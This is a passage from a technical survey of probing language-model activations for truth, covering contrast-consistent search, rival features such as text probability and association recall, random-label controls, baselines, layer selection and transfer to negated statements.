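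A feature that scored a statement lower when text recorded it as a misconception could still get all 200 new statements right. The team could identify common mistakes because reference works give the right answer, and if a mistake is common, somebody has probably corrected it in print. To rule out this rival, the team would need a popular falsehood that no text corrects, and would still have to know that it was false. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that better datasets can eliminate some rivals, but that eliminating all of them would make reliable labelling impossible.

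Researchers can partly separate truth from what texts record by using facts that people can work out but have not written down. Hardly any text will contain "48,613 plus 27,958 is 76,571", and anyone with an atlas can find which of two obscure towns is further north, even if nobody has compared them. If a probe can tell true statements of this kind from false ones, its success would be hard to explain by what texts record. Failure would be weaker evidence, because the model may have got the answer wrong or may not have worked it out by the layer being probed.

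### Contrast-consistent search

Labels cause much of this trouble, and contrast-consistent search (CCS) does without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) for questions that people cannot answer reliably, where correct labels would not be available. CCS relies on a logical property of truth: if a statement is true, its negation is false. They argued that few other features in a language model are likely to behave this way.

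The method starts with yes-no questions. For each question, the researchers write one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and record the activation for each. To hide which word the text ends with, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each pair of activations into two probabilities, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Fitting makes the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

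consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could meet this condition by always answering 0.5, so the confidence penalty pushes the smaller probability towards 0. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.04, a total of 0.05. When both probabilities are 0.5, the penalties are 0 and 0.25. Neither formula uses labels, so fitting the probe doesn't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues scored both options and kept the better one, so the accuracy can't fall below 50%.

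"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) with six models on ten datasets. CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, excluding one model that had trained on most of the datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment for models that favour one answer, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. Adding wrongly answered questions to the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

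These are good results for a method that uses no labels in fitting. Whether CCS finds truth, however, depends on the claim that few other features are consistent, and Levinstein and Herrmann argue that many are. Take any property P, such as being commonly believed. Either a statement x is true and has P, or it is false or lacks P, so the two probabilities always add up to 1:

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not-x or not-P(x)) = 1

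A probe satisfies the consistency condition if the probabilities it assigns to a statement and its negation sum to one, whether or not they are the probabilities that each is true.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved something more general. Sort the questions into two groups in any way at all, even by tossing a coin. Let h be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for those in the other, and suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then:

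consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

So an arbitrary sorting achieves the lowest possible penalty. A second theorem covers probes with a higher penalty. If a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2 for a question, changing these to 0.1 and 0.8 reverses its answer, but the sum still differs from 1 by 0.1. Repeating this for other questions can produce any set of answers at the same penalty. The proof of this theorem uses a corrected confidence penalty that treats values near 0 and 1 alike.

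The proofs show that such outputs would be optimal, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be unable to produce them from real activations. The argument about "true and P" also depends on the right pairing. Suppose a probe applied "true and commonly believed" to each sentence separately. "Bratislava is in Slovakia" would get 0 because most people reject it, and its negation would get 0 because it is false. The two outputs add up to 0, so the consistency penalty is 1. This probe would be penalized only on statements where truth and common belief disagree. With 40 such statements in 1,000, the average penalty would be 0.04. A probe for common belief alone would have no penalty, provided that people who accept a statement reject its negation and vice versa.

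CCS can find the wrong feature. Levinstein and Herrmann reconstructed it on LLaMA 30b, using simple statements about science and companies paired with their negations. The probes had very low penalties, between 0.003 and 0.013 in the runs they report in detail, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. Most probes had learned to detect negation. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones, regardless of truth. Subtracting each group's average is meant to hide the word "not", but it removes only the average difference between the two groups. The reported probes had a hidden layer that could pick up other differences.

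Farquhar and colleagues used Chinchilla-70B, a DeepMind model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt as a deliberate distraction. CCS and two standard methods of finding structure in unlabelled data then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. The standard methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and CCS did so perfectly in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting weights. Describing a person's opinion of the review in the prompt had a similar effect. Logistic regression with labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews, but it was less prominent than the added word.

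They also found that CCS tends to give the same answers as principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most, without using logical consistency. This suggests that CCS's success comes mostly from the paired texts and little from the consistency condition. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the texts in a pair, the words "Yes" and "No", and implicitly assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

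Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which trains a probe without truth labels, sometimes finds truth rather than a similar property. Marks and Tegmark trained it on city statements paired with their negations, and in the larger LLaMA-2 models its accuracy on other datasets was comparable to that of supervised probes. But the training loss alone does not show whether a probe tracks truth or only detects negation. Checking this requires labelled statements on which the two kinds of probe would give different answers, so researchers who use CCS still have to construct them.

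### Probable text

A probe meant to detect truth in a language model may instead detect how probable the text is. Models learn by predicting text, and "The city of Paris is in" is more often followed by "France" than by "Peru". Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of the statements in their datasets and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to them. It was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for statements translating Spanish words into English. On these datasets, a probe that detected probable text would therefore appear to detect truth.

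Adding "not" reverses the relationship between truth and probability. "France" is still the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the statement false. The correlation was −0.63 for the negated city statements and −0.89 for the negated translations. Researchers can therefore use negated statements to separate truth from probability, as well as to test whether probes transfer to new sentence forms.

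Marks and Tegmark also built a dataset to isolate probability. It contains 10,000 pieces of text that state no facts, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, according to LLaMA-13B. They trained probes to distinguish the two kinds of ending, then tested them on true and false statements. The probes did well on some datasets, such as the Spanish translations, but worse than chance on others, especially where false statements tend to be more probable than true ones. If truth probes merely detected probable text, the two kinds of probe should have performed alike.

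This is good evidence that the activations contain information about truth beyond the probability of the text, but it doesn't exclude every related property. Marks and Tegmark mention that a model might instead represent "close association", such as that between "Beijing" and "China". A probe trained to recognize likely endings in text that states no facts might not detect such associations between names.

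### Recall of stored associations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling stored information about the subject, and only incidentally whether the result is true. For example, Barack Obama and Chicago often appear together in text. A model can use this association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly with "Chicago", but the same association can lead it to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong. If both answers come from the same process, the activations may look much the same.

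To test this, they gave two models 12,293 incomplete statements based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. LLaMA-3-8B completed 3,506 correctly. For each wrong answer, they stopped attention from carrying information out of the subject's tokens (such as "Barack Obama") and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as "associated", meaning that it relied on something stored about the subject. LLaMA-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 "unassociated" ones.

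They then trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error. In LLaMA-3-8B, the AUROC for unassociated errors was between 0.91 and 0.93, depending on which internal signals the probe used. For associated errors, it was between 0.58 and 0.69, not far above guessing. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. The probes for associated errors were trained on such errors, so unfamiliar examples do not explain the low scores. Associated errors are also more common for subjects people are likely to ask about. They made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% about the least popular.

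A probe can therefore look like a good truth detector because most of the errors it is tested on are guesses about unfamiliar subjects. The conclusion that internal states do not reflect truth is harder to establish, because Cheang and colleagues studied the model's own answers, and mainly the activations from which it produced them. When a model answers "Chicago", it may have learned the fact wrong. A feature that marked what the model has learned as true would then wrongly mark that answer as true. The low scores are therefore consistent with either a recall feature or a truth feature in a model that is mistaken.

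Researchers can separate these explanations with statements they supply, if the model knows the right answer. Suppose a model correctly places Tijuana in Mexico. The false statement "The city of Tijuana is in the United States." still links two names that often appear together, because the city lies on the border. A feature that marked association would be high for this statement, while one that marked truth would be low. Most datasets contain few such statements, because taking a country from another row of a table usually gives one that has little to do with the city. The team should add some of these misleading pairs and report accuracy on them separately.

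### Statements that fit neither label

Researchers can leave out statements about places that do not exist, such as El Dorado, but a two-way probe given one will still classify it as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that this forced choice distorts probe results. They also object to treating labels as a record of what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau may have no information either way.

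One three-label scheme classifies statements by how strongly the model's knowledge supports them. A statement counts as true if its support passes a threshold, false if the support for its negation does, and "neither" if both fall short. This use of "true" is closer to good evidential support than to the minimal reading, on which a statement's truth doesn't depend on what any model has learned. A researcher who uses three labels should therefore say whether "neither" means that the statement has no truth value or that the model has no information about it.

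Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad could not inspect the models' training data, so they used invented names to write statements about things a model cannot have learned, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They wrote similar statements about medicines and word meanings, and tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their method trains three linear probes, for true, false and "neither" statements, each separating one class from the other two. It then combines the scores into three probabilities. The method uses the activations at every token and can return more than one label when the evidence is unclear.

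The two-way probes often confidently labelled statements about invented places as true or false, even though the researchers had adjusted the probes so they could abstain. The three-way probe did much better. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models carry a third signal, distinct from true and false. The experiment supports the claim that such a signal can be decoded, but it is less certain what the signal represents, because every "neither" statement contains made-up names and a probe could succeed by detecting unfamiliar words. They acknowledge the need for further checks on whether the invented statements are a good proxy for what a model does not know.

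They also report that the direction for "true" is not the exact opposite of the direction for "false", and infer that models do not encode truth and falsehood along a single axis. Part of this may come from the method. Suppose true, false and "neither" statements form three clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The direction that separates each cluster from the other two points towards its own corner, so the directions for "true" and "false" are 120 degrees apart instead of 180. A single line still separates the true statements from the false ones perfectly. The finding is a reason to test probes on statements that are neither true nor false, but it does not show that a truth direction is a mistake when every statement is one or the other.

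### How the boundary moves when the labels change

In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used some of the same data and the same kind of probe to measure how much a probe depends on which group the "neither" statements go in. They first trained probes to separate true statements from everything else. Then they moved the statements with invented names into the "true" group, trained new probes, and counted how many actually true statements the old probes had accepted and the new ones rejected. They did the same with statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and with random numbers that resembled activations.

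The table gives these losses as a percentage of all the true test statements, across 16 models.

| Material moved into the "true" group | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements with invented names | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Statements from fiction | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Random numbers | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

The effect is large for word meanings. The new probes rejected 3,233 (47%) of the 6,915 true statements that the original probes accepted. Dies and colleagues attribute the pattern to familiarity. In their explanation, Bikini Bottom appears in the models' training text, so statements about it occupy a distinct region of activation space, whereas statements with invented names lie close to factual ones.

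The results support this explanation better for word meanings than for cities, where invented names had hardly more effect than random numbers. Some of the difference between subjects may be due to the amount of relabelled material. The word data had about 3,500 statements with invented names and 2,500 true ones, while the city data had more true statements than ones with invented names. But the amount of material is unlikely to explain why about 2,400 fictional statements about words had so much less effect than the 3,500 with invented names.

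Dies and colleagues describe the rejected statements as beliefs that the model has retracted, but the model did not change in this experiment. It computed the same activations for the same statements, and only the labels and the probe were different. They also ran a version without probes, in which they put 100 "neither" statements in the prompt and asked the models directly whether true statements were correct. The models stopped accepting 36.3% of the true city statements when the prompt contained invented names, compared with 26.1% when it contained fiction. The city statements had been the most stable under probing but were the least stable here, so a boundary that barely moves in the activations does not guarantee steady answers.

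The team in the city study left out places that do not exist, and the figures suggest that labeling them differently would have changed how the probe classified statements about only a few real cities. That choice would have mattered much more in a study of word meanings. Given the result on the 200 added statements, the team can report that a logistic probe on this model's activations classifies statements of the form "The city of X is in Y." about real cities as true or false with about 96% accuracy, and with about 92% accuracy where most people are wrong about the city.

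## Showing that the result comes from the model and not from the probe

The team fitted its probe to 800 labelled statements, so some of the 96% accuracy could come from the labels and the fitting rather than from anything the model computed. The activations of almost any network, including an untrained one, "contain information about truth" in the standard mathematical sense of information, so researchers do not rule out this possibility by saying, as they often do, that a model's activations contain such information.

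### Why the activations cannot add information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If half the statements are true, someone who has not read a statement is uncertain about its label T by one bit, so H(T) = 1. The information that the text S carries about the label is the amount by which the text could reduce this uncertainty:

I(T; S) = H(T) − H(T | S)

The cities' locations don't change during the study, so each statement has exactly one correct label. A reader with a perfect atlas would have no uncertainty about the label after reading the statement, so H(T | S) is zero and the statement carries the whole bit of information about its label.

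The model computes an activation from the text by a fixed rule g. According to the data-processing inequality, applying a rule to data cannot add information:

I(T; g(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

However much the model learned in training, its activations hold no more information about a statement's truth than the statement itself does.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used this inequality to question probing in general. They studied grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun, in an earlier language model called BERT. They assumed that no two sentences produce the same activations, which is plausible because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. Someone could then recover the sentence from the activations in principle. Recovering it (written BERT⁻¹) is also a rule applied to data, so the inequality applies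 twice:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms must be equal. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does. The same reasoning applies to truth, and also to a network with random weights or an encrypted copy of the sentence.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers who want to measure information should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the best estimate. Suppose a probe is right 96% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.96. It leaves about 0.24 bits of uncertainty, so the activations must carry at least 0.76 bits. A better probe would raise that minimum. But for truth we already know that the text carries one bit, so there is little left to estimate. Pimentel and colleagues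 suggest studying how easily a probe can extract the information, but they do not offer a way to measure this.

### Information that a simple probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed such a measure a few months earlier. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in code. The messages carry full information about the enemy's plans, but nobody without the key can use it. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors:

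I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Here R is the input, such as an activation. A predictor's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct label. H_V(T | R) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can reach given R, and H_V(T) is the lowest without R. The difference between the two is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. If V contains only linear probes, the difference measures how much information about the label a linear probe can extract from the activations.

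Usable information can increase as a network processes a text, just as decoding a message makes it more useful. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more carefully that the processing creates no new information but makes existing information easier to use, so the original inequality still holds.

A small example shows why a linear probe is informative. The statements "Paris is in France" and "Lima is in Peru" are true, and "Paris is in Peru" and "Lima is in France" are false. A linear probe that receives only how often each word appears in a statement can only give each word a weight and add the weights up. The two true statements together contain the same words as the two false ones, so the two pairs have the same total score. No choice of weights can therefore put both true statements above the cut-off and both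 false ones below it. If a linear probe succeeds on the model's activations, the model must already have combined the city with the country.

However, the combination need not be a judgement about truth. A network with random weights also combines information about cities and countries, and a probe with thousands of weights might use this to memorise examples. A linear probe's failure is not decisive either, because the model's later layers contain non-linear steps and may use information that the probe cannot.

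### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising the word and remembering its label. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the second could have achieved much more of its score by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang call the difference *selectivity*:

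selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

This gives 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network.

The city team can toss a coin for each city and give every statement about that city the same random label. But suppose each of its 1,000 statements names a different city. A probe could then learn nothing about the test cities' random labels, and would score about 50% however good it was at memorising. The team needs a second statement for each city, so that every city appears in one true statement and one false one. It puts one of the two in the training set at random and the other in the test set, then fits one probe to the real labels and another, with the same settings, to the random ones. If the scores are 93% and 70%, then:

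selectivity = 93 − 70 = 23 percentage points

With 1,000 test statements, sampling error gives the gap between the probe and the control a range of about 20 to 26 points. The result also depends on the coin tosses, so the team should repeat them. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) ran its random control ten times and averaged the scores. For numerical predictions, it also reports the share of the control's error that the real probe removes. For the city probe, that share is 1 − 7/30, or 77%.

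In this design, memorising cities lowers the real probe's score, so the 70% is not the part of the 93% that comes from memorising. If the probe learned that Paris goes with "true", it would get the test statement about Paris wrong, because that statement is false. This may be why the probe scores a little below the original 96%. The control shows that this kind of probe can recognise cities and remember labels for them, so the team should check whether memorising labels for anything else could raise the real probe's score. Countries are an obvious candidate, since a dataset might contain mostly true statements about France and mostly false ones about Peru.

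*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem. Its probes predicted whether copying a model's internal state from one run into another would lead to a solution, and states from early in a chain of reasoning succeeded more often. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved the success rate at each position but broke any other link between states and labels. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another. The city team could also shuffle labels among statements that name the same country.

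Pimentel and colleagues question Hewitt and Liang's control, asking why a probe should be penalised for memorising when memory is a large part of knowing a language. This objection carries less weight for truth. The model must have memorised where Paris is, but if the probe memorises it too, the score is weaker evidence about the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more difficult objection to the control. Its own probing method scored about 74% on random word labels, although other tests had suggested that the method learned little by itself. Random labels are easy to learn when the activations clearly distinguish the words, so a high control score partly reflects the model. The 70% for cities is ambiguous for the same reason.

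Some studies shuffle the labels of individual examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this on a three-class task, and average accuracy fell to 33%, compared with 69% to 91% on the real labels. Shuffling can reveal mistakes in the evaluation, such as testing on training examples. It cannot measure how much a probe memorises, because the shuffled label of a new example is unrelated to anything in the training set, so every probe will score near chance.

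### Word counts, untrained models and the model's own answer

A classifier trained only on the text shows how well the wording alone predicts the labels. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence about the model only to the extent that it beats both such a classifier and a guess of the most common label. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) probed for answers that flatter the user. A word-count classifier scored only 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC below the activation probe for one model and 0.03 to 0.08 below it for another, so the flattering answers were evidently easy to recognise from their wording.

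Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score from simple inputs the floor and the best possible score the ceiling, and reports how much of the gap between them a probe covers. If word counts label 60% of statements correctly and a perfect reader would label all of them correctly, a probe with 96% covers 36 of the 40 points, or 90%. The measure fails when the floor is well below chance. That could happen with the paired cities, where a word-count classifier that has seen "Paris" in a true statement will tend to label the false statement about Paris true.

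Testing an untrained copy of the model shows whether training mattered. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on its activations for statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, while all four probes reached 1.0 on the trained model. Bao and colleagues conclude that the truth direction is a product of training, and the evidence is strong for this dataset. Truth is a harder test for an untrained network than grammar is. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% on parts of speech with an untrained network, because knowing the word is usually enough to know its part of speech. But a model also learns during training which text is probable, so this control cannot show whether a probe detects truth or another learned property, such as probability.

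The last comparison uses the model's own probability. One version takes the probability the model gives to the statement as a piece of text. Another asks the model whether the statement is correct. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) showed the model six worked examples, offered A for "correct" and B for "incorrect", and calculated

score = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If this score sorts the statements as well as the probe does, the decoding claim still holds, because the information comes from the model. But the probe has then found nothing that the model's output doesn't already show. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report that in some settings common probes did worse than asking the model directly without examples, even though the probes were trained on labelled data.

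### Choosing a layer, a token and a random seed

A team that tries many probes and reports the best test score will usually overstate its result. Suppose probes on ten neighbouring layers would each be 94% accurate on an unlimited supply of statements. With 200 test statements, each measured score will typically be off by about 1.7 points, and the best of the ten will average between 96% and 97% if the errors are independent. In practice, probes on neighbouring layers make many of the same errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but a reported 96% could easily come from a probe that is really 95% accurate. Trying several token positions or random seeds inflates the best score further.

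The simplest remedy is to make these choices without the test statements. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* picked its layer by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the training data and checking on the rest. Bao and colleagues chose the layer by how far true and false statements differ. That method also uses labels, so it should leave out the test statements too. Poulis and colleagues avoided the choice by reporting every layer. Accuracy alone can still be a poor guide. In Hewitt and Liang's study, ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise.

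A probe's result may also depend on which token it reads. Poulis and colleagues compared prompts ending in a colon with plain statements ending in a full stop, so they reran the prompts with a full stop to check whether the punctuation mattered. The results were consistent in the layers where truth directions appear. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied last-token probes to earlier tokens and found confident scores on words such as "the" and "city", before the sentence had made a claim. The probes had not been fitted to those positions, so this is little evidence about their accuracy at the full stop, but it is a good reason not to read a confident score as the model's judgement.

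The settings used to fit a probe can also change its direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) varied how strongly logistic regression penalises large weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the probe relied on different features. The paper therefore used a direction that does not depend on such a setting. A team that interprets its probe's direction, and not only its score, should report how much the direction changes with these settings.

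*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests treating the whole probing procedure as a statistical test. Researchers repeat the procedure on null cases, such as models with random weights or data with shuffled labels, and compare the real result with the null results. If the repetitions include the search for the best layer, they also show how much the search inflates the score. If the labels were unrelated to the activations, the real score would have at most a 1 in 100 chance of beating the scores of all 99 shuffled runs.

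Researchers should also say which uncertainty their error bars cover. Bao and colleagues averaged three runs with the same training data, which captures variation in the fitting but not in the choice of statements. Poulis and colleagues tested on 300 to 600 statements per task, so a score of 96% would have a margin of error of roughly two points either way. If several statements name the same city, they are not independent, so researchers should resample whole cities when they calculate the margin.

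A probe score of 0.5 for a single statement might mean that the model has no clear information or that the probe is poor. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use conformal prediction, which sets aside some labelled statements and uses the probe's scores on them to decide which labels to keep for a new statement. If new statements resemble those set aside, the method can guarantee that the labels it keeps include the correct one at a chosen rate, such as at least 90% of the time. It still measures uncertainty about the researchers' labels, which may differ from the model's own.

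Suppose the city team chose its layer by cross-validation and then ran the other comparisons on its original 200 test statements.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic probe on the trained model | 96% |
| Word-count classifier | 52% |
| Logistic probe on an untrained copy | 54% |
| Probability of the text, with a fitted cut-off | 88% |
| Asking the model directly | 91% |

The team can now report that a logistic probe classifies statements of the form "The city of X is in Y." as true or false from this model's activations with about 96% accuracy. The team can also say that this accuracy depends on what the model learned in training, and that neither the wording of the statements nor labels memorised for individual cities can explain it.

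## Testing the probe on new sentence forms and subjects

Every statement in the city study has the form "The city of X is in Y.", and the team's claim so far is limited to that form. To claim more, the team has to test the probe on other kinds of sentences. Researchers call success in such a test transfer, or generalisation. The early truth probes failed on statements with "not" added, which is one of the smallest changes anyone can make to a statement.

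### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30b, an older Meta model with 60 layers, using activations from layers 52, 56 and 60. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, which had been left out of the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of these statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be about 50% accurate, but the probes labelled only 37% to 41% of the negated statements correctly. When statements about companies were negated, accuracy fell from 72–77% to 43–56%.

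A probe with no information about negated statements would get about half of them right. A score well below half means the probe's output still varies with truth, but in the wrong direction. Reversing every answer would raise a score of 37% to 63%.

This helps narrow down what the probe detects. A probe that ignored negation would give each negated statement the same label as the original, so its accuracy would fall from 82% to 18%. A probe for "true and contains no negation", one of the rival properties on Levinstein and Herrmann's list, would label every negated statement false and get about half right. The actual scores lie between these two. A probe for truth would change its answer every time a statement was negated. If negation was equally likely to change this probe's right and wrong answers, it changed only about a third of them.

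Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the original subjects, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned some feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data.

The second test was hard in two ways. The 550 negated statements were about 3% of the training data, so a probe could ignore "not" and make few extra training errors. The training data also contained the original version of every negated statement in the test, so a probe that had memorised the original's label would get the negation wrong. The result is good evidence that these probes did not track truth, but weaker evidence that the model had no feature that did. Levinstein and Herrmann expected that more negated examples would produce better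 probes.

### A direction that flips with negation

*Truth is Universal* explains the failure by proposing that activations vary with truth along two directions. It approximates the activation a of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements on that subject in that form, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both forms. The direction t_P points from false to true for plain statements but from true to false for negated ones, because a negative p reverses the sign of the last term.

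Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, both averages are zero, t_G = (1, 0), and t_P = (0, 2). A difference-in-means probe trained only on the two plain statements in the table below has the direction (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4).

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score along t_G | Score from the plain-trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 10 |
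| The city of Lagos is in Peru. | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −1 | −10 |
| The city of Lagos is not in Peru. | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | 1 | −6 |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | −1 | 6 |

The plain-trained probe gets both plain statements right and both negated ones wrong. In general, its score for a true negated statement is

2 (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 2 (|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The probe therefore reverses true and false on negated statements if t_P is longer than t_G, as in the table. If the two are equally long, it performs at chance on these statements, and if t_G is longer, it transfers to them.

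Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements solves the problem, because t_P cancels out. The true statements then average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference lies along t_G. If only 3% of the statements were negated, t_P would keep 94% of its length. This may help explain Levinstein and Herrmann's second result, although the calculation applies only loosely to their probes, which were neural networks.

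The product τp is +1 whenever the statement would be true with any "not" removed. So t_P marks whether the city is in the country, while t_G marks whether the whole sentence is true.

*Truth is Universal* tested the equation on layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, using six subjects that included cities, Spanish translations and inventors. It estimated both directions from five subjects and tested them on the sixth. Along t_G, the AUROC was close to 1 for both plain and negated statements. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for plain statements but close to 0 for negated ones. The general direction also worked for statements joined by "and" or "or" and for German translations, none of which were in the training data. Models from Google and Mistral showed the same structure.

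Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer *Truth is Universal* had used, each explained about 33%. After that, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share shrank. As expected from the lengths of the two directions, probes trained on plain city statements had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10, but transferred well from the middle layers on.

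Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction structure is a transitional stage in the model's processing. This fits the simple interpretation of t_P, in which the model first represents that Lagos does not go with Peru and only later processes the word "not". But the choice of layer cannot explain every probe failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in the last nine layers of their model.

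### Stronger models and harder tasks

Bao and colleagues argue that the difference comes from the models and not the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about each of the six subjects and tested them on the negations of those statements. The probes failed on all six subjects with Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the version of that model trained to follow instructions. Bao and colleagues' reason for not blaming the probes is that the four kinds gave similar results in the stronger models.

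However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe could pass while getting many statements wrong. They also used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched, and a later layer might have done better. The trend is still suggestive, particularly given that late-layer probes failed in the older LLaMA 30b.

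Bao and colleagues then tested Llama-3.1-8B with probes trained on both plain and negated statements. The probes transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", and to question answering. One test paired each question from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, with one correct and one incorrect answer. The probes trained on simple statements generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself, which is surprising because training on the same kind of material usually helps.

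The other test used the model's own answers to trivia questions, 55.3% of which were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. So about 20% of the rejected answers were correct, and the probe classified about 67% of all the answers correctly, compared with the 55% it would have got by accepting every answer. The probe does transfer to these answers, but its accuracy is far below the near-perfect scores on simple statements.

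Poulis and colleagues found a sharper limit on transfer when they kept the subject the same but made the task harder. They used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Judging this requires the same kind of knowledge as the plain city statements, plus counting. At layer 25, probes trained on plain statements transferred well to negated and joined statements but poorly to counts over five cities. Training on counts over two cities did not help; those probes had an AUROC of 0.57 on counts over five. A probe trained on counts over five cities reached 0.82, so the activations did contain information that distinguished true counts from false ones.

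This comparison helps to explain a low transfer score, which can have two causes. The model may not have worked out whether the statement is true, or its activations may separate true from false along a different direction. The first explanation is unlikely if a probe fitted to the new task does well, as it did with five cities. If the fitted probe also does badly, the low transfer score is weak evidence about whether truth has one direction or several. This happened with sums with three operations, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", where the fitted probe had an AUROC of only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether they were correct.

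Results were more encouraging for a probe trained on equations with a single operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52". It had an average AUROC of 0.96 on plain, negated and joined city statements, although its training data included no statements about cities. Shared vocabulary seems unlikely to explain this.

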